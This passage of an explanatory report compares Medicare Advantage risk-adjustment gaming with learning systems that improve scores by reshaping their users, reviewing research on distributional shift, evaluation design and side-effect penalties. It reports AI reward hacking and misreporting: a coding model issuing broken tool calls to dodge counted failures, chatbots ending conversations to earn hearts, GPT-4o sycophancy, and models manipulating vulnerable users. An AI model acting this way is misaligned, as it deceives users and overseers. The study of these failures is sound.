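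Nobody can observe those records, so MedPAC has to assume that people of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status are equally ill on average in both systems. MedPAC overstates the effect of coding if members of private plans are sicker, and understates it if they are healthier. Laboratory tests offer a partial check on this assumption. One study that MedPAC cites found that obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans, although diabetes was. Another study found that private plans recorded obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. Together, these findings support MedPAC's view that much of the difference comes from coding, but the result for diabetes suggests that some of it may reflect real differences in illness.

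MedPAC's selection estimate depends on a similar assumption, that people who switched from traditional Medicare are a guide to people who did not. *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage*, the study by Humana's staff, objects to this assumption. The estimate could be substantially wrong if the two groups differ in ways that MedPAC's matching misses. MedPAC replies that two recent studies of people who joined private plans as soon as they became eligible found even more favourable selection than it finds among switchers.

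Private plans' bids give some support to MedPAC's total. Without correction for selection and coding, the bids imply that plans spend 28% less on medical care than traditional Medicare would on the same people. With MedPAC's corrections, the saving is 18%. Three recent studies put it at 12% to 16%, although two used small, unrepresentative samples and the third left out some kinds of spending. The comparison suggests that the combined effect of selection and coding is large, but it cannot show how much is due to each.

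### Cutting every plan's score

Medicare's oldest remedy is an across-the-board cut, which began at 3.41% in 2010 and reached 5.9% in 2018. The cut recovers money but barely changes the incentive to record more diagnoses, because a diagnosis of vascular disease worth $3,620 before the cut is still worth about $3,400 after it.

The cut is also unfair to plans that record fewer diagnoses. *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* (2025) found that the 20 largest contracts in 2014 inflated scores by 1.1% to 22.2%. According to MedPAC, 16% of members in 2024 were in organisations whose coding did not raise scores enough to offset the cut, so those organisations lost money, while others kept most of what they had gained.

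MedPAC illustrates how this affects competition with two plans that would each spend $900 a month on the same members. The first has an average risk score of 0.97, and the second, which records more diagnoses, averages 1.03. The first receives $15 per member each month to spend on extra benefits, and the second receives $52. Even a plan with the top quality rating would receive only $49 if its risk score were 0.97. Recording more diagnoses therefore helps a plan attract members slightly more than earning the top rating does.

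A larger cut for plans that code more would be fairer. MedPAC has described a version with three tiers, each with its own cut. But a plan could still gain by recording more diagnoses within its tier, and would have a new reason to stay just below the next one.

### Removing diagnoses that are easy to inflate

Version 28, the latest version of Medicare's formula, goes further by changing which diagnoses count. CMS phased it in between 2024 and 2026. It removes some diagnoses, such as angina, that private plans recorded far more often than traditional Medicare did. It also gives diabetes the same weight with or without complications, so recording complications no longer raises a plan's payment.

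MedPAC estimates that private plans' scores in 2024 would have been 18% too high under the old formula and 9% under the new formula, version 28. The new formula generally had the most effect on the organisations that coded most intensively. Where scores had been 20% to 25% too high, the excess fell by 11.5 percentage points on average, while scores already below traditional Medicare's level changed little. But three organisations that each had an excess of almost 15% under the old formula had excesses of 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% under the new one. Marr, Ryan and Meyers (2026), in *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers*, also found large differences between insurers when they applied both formulas to records from 2021.

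Insurers warn that lower payments will raise premiums or reduce benefits. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropic organisation, cites evidence that plans have so far absorbed more than three-quarters of the loss from version 28 and left benefits and premiums largely unchanged. MedPAC found that the money available for extra benefits reached a record in 2026, because plans had lowered their bids.

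The improvement may not last, because plans can learn which of the remaining diagnoses pay best. When CMS removed some easily inflated diagnoses in an earlier revision, MedPAC saw coding intensity grow faster during the changeover. Correa and Patil note in *The Game(ing) isn't Over* that plans also adapted to the 5.9% cut. The overpayment left after the cut grew from about 4% in 2019 to about 10% in 2022 and 2023.

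### Restricting where diagnoses come from

From 2027 CMS will ignore diagnoses that come only from chart reviews with no link to a record of a visit. It makes an exception for people who have switched insurers. CMS expects the change to lower payments by 1.53%, or by 1.78% without the exception. Insurers' representatives supported limits on these reviews, although AHIP (2026) objected to the combined effect of the cuts CMS had proposed.

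Some of the lost diagnoses will be real, because plans also use chart reviews to add conditions that a doctor diagnosed but left off the bill. Plans can recover those by getting doctors to record them properly, but may be able to recover doubtful ones the same way. Brookings' *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice*, a letter by one of its researchers, warns that if insurers recover most of these diagnoses, Medicare will need a larger across-the-board cut. MedPAC has recommended since 2016 that Medicare also ignore diagnoses found only in health risk assessments.

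CMS was more cautious about the rest of the formula, postponing a plan to recalculate the weights from newer data and leaving the across-the-board cut at 5.9%. In January, CMS (2026) had proposed an average payment increase of 0.09% for 2027, partly because of the planned recalculation. The final increase was 2.48%, according to RISE's *CMS releases final rate notice*. The postponement accounts for about 2.2 of the 2.4 percentage points of difference.

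Another option is to calculate the weights from private plans' own data. If every plan records a disease more often, the average cost per recorded case falls, and so does the payment for each case. This would correct for the average level of coding, but a plan that recorded more than its rivals would still gain. Johnson (2026) makes the same point in *Accuracy of Medicare Advantage risk adjustment at the plan level*, a presentation to MedPAC.

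### Audits

Auditors can check whether a patient's medical chart supports each diagnosis, and Medicare can reclaim the money if it doesn't. Until recently these audits were too rare and too small to deter much. For payment years up to 2017, CMS audited about 5% of contracts a year, examined 201 members in each, and could reclaim overpayments only for those members.

Suppose a contract has 50,000 members and its overpayments are spread evenly among them. An audit of 201 members would recover 0.4% of the money. The contract has a one-in-twenty chance of being audited, so the plan could expect to repay two cents of every $100 it overcharged.

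In 2023 CMS adopted a rule that would let it apply the error rate in a sample to a larger group of members, starting with payments for 2018. Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal court struck down the rule because CMS had not followed proper rulemaking procedure. CMS has appealed and has announced that it will audit every contract, but how much it can recover remains uncertain.

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services audited one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan and found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years (Pifer Parduhn, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*, 2026). In August 2026 a Florida medical group agreed to pay $542 million after the Justice Department accused it of inventing diagnoses between 2020 and 2024 (Pifer Parduhn, *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement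 for overbilling Medicare*, 2026). Humana did not buy the group until 2025. Settlements of this size are a much stronger deterrent than the old audits, but they require evidence of wrongdoing.

Audits also miss the overpayments that come from accurate records. UnitedHealth said in July 2026 that an outside review had found support in medical records for almost 97% of the diagnoses from its home visits, as reported in Pifer Parduhn's *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported* (2026). Even if all those diagnoses are correct, traditional Medicare might not have recorded them, and its weights are based on records that omit many such cases.

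### AI and the cost of finding a diagnosis

Geruso and Layton note that an insurer will pay a contractor $1 to search charts if the search brings in $1.50. Software that does the same search for 10 cents makes it worth looking for diagnoses that would bring in only 20 cents on average. The software could also help doctors keep better records, but better records would raise payments too unless Medicare adjusted its weights.

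MedPAC reports that some plans and their contractors use AI to pick the charts most likely to produce revenue. Correa and Patil write that since version 28 was introduced, companies have been selling AI tools and training to help plans get the highest scores under the new formula. They expect this to keep coding intensity high but do not estimate its effect.

MedPAC's figures show no sudden increase in the coding gap so far. Under the old formula, the gap grew by 0.7 percentage points between 2023 and 2024, compared with about 1.6 points a year between 2019 and 2023. But the 2024 scores depend on diagnoses from 2023, so they don't reflect tools that plans have adopted since. AI could also make audits cheaper, and CMS has said it will use more advanced technology for them.

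### Using information the provider cannot change

The most direct defence is to adjust only for traits that the provider cannot influence, but these may predict results poorly, and the provider then has a reason to select again. Suppose the health authority stops using the clinic's labels and expects 76% of all patients to succeed, the average at other clinics. Relabelling no longer helps the clinic, but refusing the hard cases now raises its ratio to 72/60.8, or 1.184.

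Adjusting for age would be a compromise, since the clinic cannot change it. Suppose 30 of the 100 people are over 70, and 15 of them are hard cases, compared with five of the 70 younger people. The authority would then expect success rates of 62.5% for the older group and about 82% for the younger one.

| Authority adjusts for | All 100 treated, honest records | 20 easy cases relabelled as hard | Hard cases refused |
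|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's labels | 1.053 | 1.194 | 1.059 |
| Age | 1.053 | 1.053 | 1.151 |
| Nothing | 1.053 | 1.053 | 1.184 |

Adjusting for age removes the reward for relabelling but only a quarter of the extra reward for selection that comes from dropping the labels.

Medicare can remove the diagnoses that are easiest to inflate without losing much accuracy, since version 28 appears to predict spending at least as well as the formula it replaced. Medicare would lose far more accuracy if it returned to demographic traits alone, which explained less than 1% of the variation in people's spending, against more than 11% for version 28. Version 28 may still encourage some selection against people with the conditions that CMS removed.

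Johnson lists other information Medicare could use, including patient surveys and records of the care people receive. Surveys are harder for a plan to influence, but they cost money and some people don't answer. Records of care are harder to inflate than diagnoses because the plan has to pay for the care, but using them would weaken the plan's reason to control costs.

When doctors joined corporate practices, scores based on diagnoses rose by a quarter, but scores based on prescriptions did not rise. Prescriptions therefore look promising as a basis for adjustment, although payments in that study did not depend on them. If they had, the practices would have had a reason to prescribe more.

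## Holding the user base fixed for a learning system

A recommender system chooses which articles, songs or films to show each user. Suppose a company scores its system on how often it correctly predicts what people will click. Of its 1,000 users, 800 have regular habits, and the system predicts 90% of their clicks. The other 200 have varied tastes, and it predicts only 40% of theirs, for an average of 80%. If 150 of the hard-to-predict users leave, the average for the remaining users rises to 87%, although the system predicts nobody's clicks any better.

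Someone at a clinic has to decide to refuse hard cases, but a learning algorithm can end up avoiding them without anyone deciding that it should, because training pushes it towards whatever raises its score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. This change of audience can appear as an improvement in a recommender's accuracy.

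"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that a learning system causes in its own inputs. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing who uses it or what its users like. The shift isn't always bad. A collision alarm that works changes its own data, because drivers who hear it avoid the crash.

### Present, hidden and revealed incentives

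Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The incentive to drive users away is present whenever some users are easier to predict than others. But it may be hidden from a recommender if training rewards the recommender only for its current prediction, because a user's departure affects only later ones. Even if the incentive is revealed, the recommender may not act on it, for example because it is too hard to learn which articles drive people away.

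A developer who doesn't know that an incentive is hidden may reveal it to the learner by accident. Krueger and colleagues were mainly concerned with meta-learning, in which an outer process compares several learners and adjusts how they learn. The outer process uses results from a longer period, which include the effects of earlier departures. The researchers used population-based training, a form of meta-learning that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A company does something similar by hand when it keeps testing new versions on live users and releasing the one with the best figures.

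### Two unit tests

Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests in which a learner can raise its score either as intended or by changing its own future inputs.

In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but it makes the other exactly zero, and so no longer random, in the next round. A learner fails to the extent that it makes such predictions.

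The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the learner's reward now and subtracts a full point in the next round. The designers trained the learner only on its immediate reward, so it should defect. Cooperating is a failure here because the learner gives up reward now to improve its own future situation.

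Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Learners under population-based training often failed, especially when the population was large and the comparisons were frequent. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also failed the second test in 10 of 30 runs, even without an outer process. It usually repeats its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating comes just after it has cooperated, when rewards are higher. The researchers had to choose the starting conditions to get this result. Otherwise, Q-learning always learned to defect.

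### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through parallel copies of the environment. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner placed there gets the benefit. A health authority could do the same by moving clinic managers to a different town every month, so that no manager would gain from driving the hard cases out of a town.

In the unit tests, context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of ten learners compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

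The researchers then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article raised a user type's interest in similar ones, and how much each type used the service depended on how much the top article interested it. They ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without population-based training, which selected learners by accuracy every ten steps.

Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed the user base and users' interests faster. Some shift was inevitable because the researchers had built it into the simulation, and a single user type usually took over within a few hundred steps. At equal levels of accuracy, population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive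 to cause shift. The 60% figure is specific to this toy simulation, but if the explanation is right, a developer who finds no problem in a weak recommender has learned little about a stronger one.

Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift in the recommender, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. The rotation was long enough, since there were 20 copies and no learner was assigned to the same one twice between comparisons. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable because the user populations drifted apart, so the best recommendations for one copy could be wrong for another. Swapping also assumes that the copies don't affect each other, which would be hard to ensure on a real service whose users talk to one another.

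### When badly served users leave

Even if every such incentive stays hidden, a user base can shift because badly served people leave. Research on participation dynamics studies how their departures and the system's retraining affect each other. In the 2018 model by Hashimoto and colleagues, where a group's error rate determines how many of its members stay, each group changes as follows:

users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers

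In one simulation, two groups start out equal in size and the system serves them about equally well. By chance, slightly fewer people from one group stay. Retraining then favours the larger group, so more people leave the smaller one, and after 500 rounds the system has almost no data from it.

In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) study where this process ends. They assume that groups with better predictions grow at the expense of the others and that nothing outside the system keeps a group from disappearing. They prove that if the developer never retrains the model, its average accuracy ends up at least as high as it began, because the users become easier to predict. In the long run only the best-served group remains. Retraining doesn't reliably prevent this, even if the developer always finds the most accurate model for the current users. Several groups can then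 coexist in principle, but any small disturbance moves the system towards one of them.

Saig and Rosenfeld show that the imperfections of real training methods can help groups coexist, for example when each group's data corrects a bias that the other's would cause. Their results cover where the process ends but not how long it takes, which could be longer than any real service lasts.

*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a recommender with two groups of users, one that likes popular items and one that likes niche items. All the niche users leave once the popular group's share of users passes a threshold, which depends on how easily the system can tell the groups apart. In one simulation the threshold was 35%, so the niche users left even when the groups were equal in size. Both groups stayed when the popular group made up 25% of users.

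The researchers also examined about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. Close to half of the people who mostly played niche music stopped using the service for at least 30 days, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. This fits the model, but people with niche tastes may be more likely to leave for other reasons, such as having accounts with several services.

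Departures can also affect who joins. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) models a user base in which a new user replaces each one who leaves, and the newcomer's group depends on who is already there. In this model, the mix of groups settles into a lasting bias. A list of existing users would omit the people who never joined because the service already seemed meant for others.

Competition can make departures less harmful. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) finds that when several services retrain on their own users, each group tends to settle with one service, and the outcome is better than with a single learner. Su and Dean (2024), in *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose*, assume that each user usually picks the service that works best for them and sometimes picks at random. Each service learns only from the people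 who chose it, yet the services together converge on a point where no small change to any of them would reduce the average error over the whole population. This works partly because everyone in the model has to use one of the services, so the overall average covers a fixed population even though each service's users change. In reality, a group that every service treats badly may stop using all of them.

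### Four ways to score the same recommender

Developers can adapt three of the earlier remedies to a learning system. A frozen evaluation set is a fixed cohort of test cases. An online experiment can follow intention-to-treat by counting every user assigned to a version, including those who left. Developers can also reweight current results to a reference population, which corrects the score for who remains, as risk adjustment does.

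The table applies each method to the recommender with 1,000 users. The last row covers a case in which the 200 hard-to-predict users consist of 50 whose clicks the system predicts 70% of the time and 150 whose clicks it predicts 30% of the time. In the final column, each click by a departed user counts as a wrong prediction.

| | Current users | Frozen set | Reweighted to the original mix | Everyone assigned |
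|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Predictions for the 200 improve from 40% to 50% | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 150 of the 200 leave at random | 87% | 80% | 80% | 74% |
| The hardest 150 leave | 89% | 80% | 86% | 76% |

When a system is scored by the plain average over its current users, losing users raises the score far more than serving them better does. If the score is computed on a fixed cohort instead, departures don't raise it, and if it counts everyone originally assigned to the system, departures lower it. Reweighting the remaining users corrects the average if the people who leave are typical of their group, but not if they are the hardest to predict.

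### Frozen evaluation sets

To build a frozen evaluation set, a developer records cases from a representative group of users, keeps them out of training and scores every new version on them. The set stays the same even if the system drives people away, so the score falls if retraining makes the system worse for the people who left.

Population-based training could also choose which learners to copy by their accuracy on a frozen set of recorded clicks instead of their live accuracy. A learner would then gain no advantage in the comparison by reshaping its user base. Krueger and colleagues did not test this, and in their simulation the recorded clicks would have gone out of date as users' interests changed.

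Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested how well scores on a fixed set of prompts predict live results for Meta's chatbot, whose users can respond to a message with a heart. They trained a second model to estimate how likely a reply was to receive a heart, then used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when real users tried each version.

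None of those ten versions had been trained directly to get hearts. When Han and colleagues trained two versions to do so, the rate rose by 9.7% in the moderate one and 28% in the aggressive one, but both asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. The aggressive version also began ending conversations for no reason, and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, so the scoring model had learned to favour goodbyes. Keeping the prompts fixed could not correct that error. A test that stops at the next reply also can't show whether the user would have carried on or come back another day.

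A frozen set also misses any problem that its designers didn't think to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after training the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline tests had generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because a small trial with real users had also gone well. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

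### Counting everyone in an online experiment

Companies usually compare two versions of a product with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one or the other. As in a medical trial, the comparison can be misleading if the company counts only the users who remain active.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes an experiment at Netflix that measured how better recommendations changed the mix of titles people watched. It compares users by the version assigned to them, but its average mix has to leave out anyone who played nothing, because they have no mix of titles. If one version made some people stop watching, the average could change even if the others watched the same titles as before. Comparing the number of people in each group who played nothing would help show whether this happened.

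Scores per message have a similar weakness, because they can rise when users simply send fewer messages. Han and colleagues assigned users at random but measured hearts per prompt, and only about one message in 1,000 receives a heart. Suppose 1,000 people send ten prompts each and give ten hearts in total, a rate of 0.1%. If the chatbot ends conversations sooner and they send only eight prompts each, the same ten hearts give a rate of 0.125%, which is 25% higher. The 28% increase in the study may well reflect more hearts, since the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a warmer tone would matter most. But the chatbot had also become more likely to end conversations, so hearts per assigned user would have been a safer measure.

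Han and colleagues also treated every prompt as an independent trial when they calculated statistical significance. One person's prompts tend to resemble each other, so this probably made the results look more certain than they were. This matters little for the 28% increase, but it matters more for the 9.7% increase, which was only moderately significant (p = 0.034).

The clearest example of a deployed system benefiting from uncounted failures is Composer, a model made by the AI coding company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains the model on real users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. Composer edits files and runs commands by issuing instructions called tool calls, which must be correctly formed. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to issue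 broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as failures, the same rule intention-to-treat applies to patients who stop taking a drug.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits had begun to fall and changed the reward. In both cases the model avoided hard tasks by the same logic that leads a cream-skimming provider to avoid hard users. The evidence comes from Cursor's own account, which gives no figures for how often the broken calls occurred or how completely the repair worked.

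Cursor reports that an improved version of Composer reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% in an A/B test. The share of its edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, which suggests a real improvement. The drop in messages alone would be weaker evidence, since a user who gives up and closes the program also sends no message.

Even if the company counts everyone assigned, it must still decide what a departure means. Someone may leave because the service failed them or because they have finished what they came to do. If the company counts every departure as a failure, it rewards a system for keeping people online whether or not that is good for them. The test also misses any departures long after it ends, and it can't count people whom earlier versions drove away before it began.

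### Reweighting to a reference population

To reweight its results, a developer multiplies each group's contribution by a weight:

weight = group's share of the reference population ÷ group's share of current users

After 150 of the recommender's 200 hard-to-predict users leave, the other 50 make up 5.9% of users instead of 20%. Reweighting restores the original mix by counting each of them about 3.4 times and everyone else 0.85 times. This cancels the effect of the change in mix, but the developer has to know which group each user belongs to. Selection can still occur within each group, as the last row of the table shows. As a group shrinks, its weighted result depends on fewer people, and reweighting becomes impossible once everyone in the group has left.

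Reweighting can also change how a system learns. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that a developer can stabilise an unstable mix of groups by training as if each group's share were twice its target share minus its current share. If the target is an even split and the groups are now at 60% and 40%, the developer trains as if they were at 40% and 60%. The smaller group then gets better predictions and grows back. Training on an even split would serve both groups equally well, which would stop the drift but not reverse it.

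A test of the method used a standard collection of small photographs, with ordinary and mirror-image pictures representing two groups of users. Accuracy was 93.5% with both groups present and 92.6% with only one. In the simulation, the mix of groups was unstable under ordinary training, but reweighting kept both groups.

Hashimoto and colleagues proposed using distributionally robust optimisation when developers don't know which group each user belongs to. The method gives extra weight to the cases with the largest errors, and the developer specifies only the size of the smallest group to protect. They tested it with 1,000 responses from online workers, who used an autocomplete system to type tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English. For the African-American English tweets, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers who said they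 would keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. Results for the Standard American English tweets fell slightly. The method can't easily distinguish a badly served minority from vandals or faulty data, which also produce large errors.

Shashidhar and colleagues found that equalising the error rates of popular and niche users reduced the bias in their simulations. But *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* shows that equalising a measure of performance keeps groups on the service only if that measure matches what makes people leave. Equal error rates won't help much, for example, if people are leaving because of the price.

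In all of these tests, the researchers either simulated the departures or asked people whether they would stay. The results show that reweighting can work if users behave as the models assume, but none of the researchers applied it to a live service and tracked who left.

*Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (2025) takes a more ambitious approach, in which the recommender learns how its choices affect the future numbers of viewers and content providers. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, this deliberately reveals the incentive to shape the user base. Knowing these effects could help a platform keep people it would otherwise lose, but a recommender scored on average accuracy could use the same knowledge to drive them away.

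### Ratings from people who choose to give them

Assistants trained on user feedback face another kind of selection, because most people never rate a reply. Even if the users stay the same, which of them give ratings can change.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in 1,000 were severe cases of distorted beliefs, the most common kind. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers warn that the increase may reflect a change in who was giving feedback. A company could check this by following a fixed panel of users and asking all of them for ratings.

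But a fixed panel would not make the ratings a good target for training. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave potentially harmful conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. After withdrawing its GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Tracking people who leave would then matter more, because they give no long-term rating.

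An assistant can also raise its average rating by treating a few people badly without losing them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes language models trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Including every user in the average would not expose this, because the manipulated users stay and give good ratings. A developer would have to identify the vulnerable users and then examine their conversations separately.

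## Baselines for AI systems

Designers can also build a counterfactual baseline into an AI system's objective. Researchers have mostly tried this to prevent side effects, meaning unwanted changes that a system causes while doing its task. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly may break a vase in its way. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so the designer subtracts a general penalty for changing things:

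total reward = task reward − β × distance between the current state and the baseline state

Here β sets the weight of the penalty. Scoring a clinic on its total gain rewards it for the difference it makes, whereas this penalty lowers the system's score for any difference it makes. The system should therefore change something only if the task reward outweighs the penalty.

### Three baselines and their faults

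*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines. In the formulas below, sₜ is the state of the world at time t, and I(s) is the state that follows s if the system does nothing for one step.

| Baseline | Formula | What the system is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | bₜ = s₀ | The world when the system started |
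| Inaction | bₜ = Iᵗ(s₀), with I applied t times | The world if the system had never acted |
| Stepwise inaction | bₜ = I(sₜ₋₁) | The world if the system had skipped only its last action |

Krakovna and colleagues tested penalties with different baselines in grid worlds, which are simple simulations where an agent moves between squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. On a scale from 0 (taking the sushi away) to 1 (leaving it alone), an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Two of the three penalties that used the starting-state baseline lowered the score to 0. The agent can no longer restore the starting state once the customer eats the sushi, so it prevents the meal, which the researchers call interference.

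An inaction baseline removes that fault, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it can reward offsetting, in which the agent undoes the results of its own task. In another grid world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. With most penalties that used this baseline, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counted as a deviation for as long as it stayed intact.

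The stepwise baseline penalises each change only once, when the agent makes it, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back. However, it also removes the reward for useful offsetting. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. To catch delayed harm, designers penalise each action for its predicted consequences, assuming that the agent does nothing afterwards. The agent is therefore penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes it. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gets no reward for preventing it.

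### The same faults in a user base

None of these experiments involved a population of users, but we can infer how each baseline would apply to one. Suppose a recommender starts with 1,000 users and is penalised for each person who is on its user list but not the baseline list, or on the baseline list but not its own. Without the recommender, 100 of these users would leave by their own choice and 60 new people would join.

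A starting-state baseline penalises the recommender for all 160 changes, even if it caused none of them. The recommender could reduce the penalty by making accounts hard to close and turning newcomers away. A fixed cohort uses the same initial list of users but scores how they fare, so there is no penalty when someone leaves and does well elsewhere.

With an inaction baseline, the comparison list contains 900 of the original users and the 60 newcomers. If good recommendations persuade 40 of the other 100 to stay, the system is penalised for each of them for as long as they remain. If it received its task reward only once for each renewed subscription, it could do best by getting those 40 people to renew and then driving them away.

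A stepwise baseline would penalise the system for the 40 only once. But suppose the system has to go offline for a day to install an update, and 30 users will leave unless it writes to them afterwards. The baseline penalises it for the loss of all 30 when it goes offline. Their departure is then the default outcome, so writing to them doesn't reduce the penalty and may add to it.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) argues that designers need a new baseline, because existing ones either let an agent undo both the results of its task and the damage it does along the way, or prevent it from undoing either. The paper suggests protecting the results, such as a vase the agent was asked to save, while letting the agent repair the damage, such as by closing a door it left open. This requires a causal map of the task. It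 also works best for tasks with a clear end, which a recommender's task doesn't have.

### When doing nothing is unsafe or undefined

Doing nothing isn't always a safe default. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car whose driving system does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that on a winding road the default outcome is always a crash, so a stepwise penalty doesn't apply when the system spills coffee in the car.

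A recommender could exploit a bad default in the same way. If doing nothing means showing a blank page, almost everyone would eventually leave, so the system would incur no penalty for driving away the people who are hardest to predict. Showing the newest or the most popular articles would be a more sensible default, but each would keep different users, so the company's choice between them affects which departures count against the system.

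Small actions can also have large and unpredictable effects. Lindner and colleagues warn that a strong penalty then stops the agent from acting at all, while a weak one may not prevent serious harm. The problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting the detailed consequences of their actions. One proposed solution is to compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact courses of events. For a user base, that could mean comparing the expected number of people in each group instead of lists of names. But this would still allow residual selection, because the recommender could replace difficult users with easier ones from the same group.

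A penalty on change also applies equally to good and bad changes. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a chemical plant penalised for the mass of its waste may use a process that releases a little poison rather than one that releases a lot of oxygen. Similarly, a penalty based on the user list is the same whether 40 people stay because they like the service or because they can't find out how to cancel.

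### Future tasks

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues replaced the penalty with a reward for remaining able to do other tasks later. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it. In a predictable environment, the reward for one possible future task is:

γ^max(n, m)

n is the number of steps the task would take from the agent's current state, m is the number from the inaction baseline, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The agent's extra reward depends on the average over many possible tasks. If γ is 0.9 and a task would take five steps from the baseline, the agent earns 0.59 for being able to do it in five steps or fewer, and 0.43 if it would need eight. The agent earns nothing for a task that would be impossible from the baseline, so it has no reason to save the sushi for later.

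Krakovna and colleagues proved that this reward, when it includes a baseline, never encourages interference in predictable environments. In their tests, agents without the baseline interfered by taking the sushi every time, while agents with it never did. When a small neural network estimated the reward, the baseline reduced interference from an average of 0.64 times per run to 0.05.

For a recommender, the future tasks could include serving each of its current users. The system would then lose reward for driving away someone who would otherwise have stayed, but not for losing someone who would have left anyway. This application is an inference. However, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that future-task rewards protect the agent's own options. A recommender could keep its ability to serve people by making it hard for them to leave, even if it served them badly.

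### Natural preference shifts

A recommender can also raise its score by changing what its users like. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed comparing these changes with natural preference shifts, which they define as the way people's tastes would change if a recommender showed them random items. They use this as an approximation to having no recommender at all. Their objective values the same recommendations in three ways:

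score = engagement given users' actual tastes + ν₁ × engagement given their initial tastes + ν₂ × engagement given their natural tastes

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much each comparison matters. If a system turns someone into a fan of extreme content, that person's actual engagement may be high, but the content scores badly by the tastes they would otherwise have had.

Carroll and colleagues tested the objective, with equal weights, on simulated users whom a recommender could make more predictable by shifting their tastes:

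| Engagement, valued by | Ordinary objective | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|
| Actual tastes | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural tastes | −1.09 | 4.57 |

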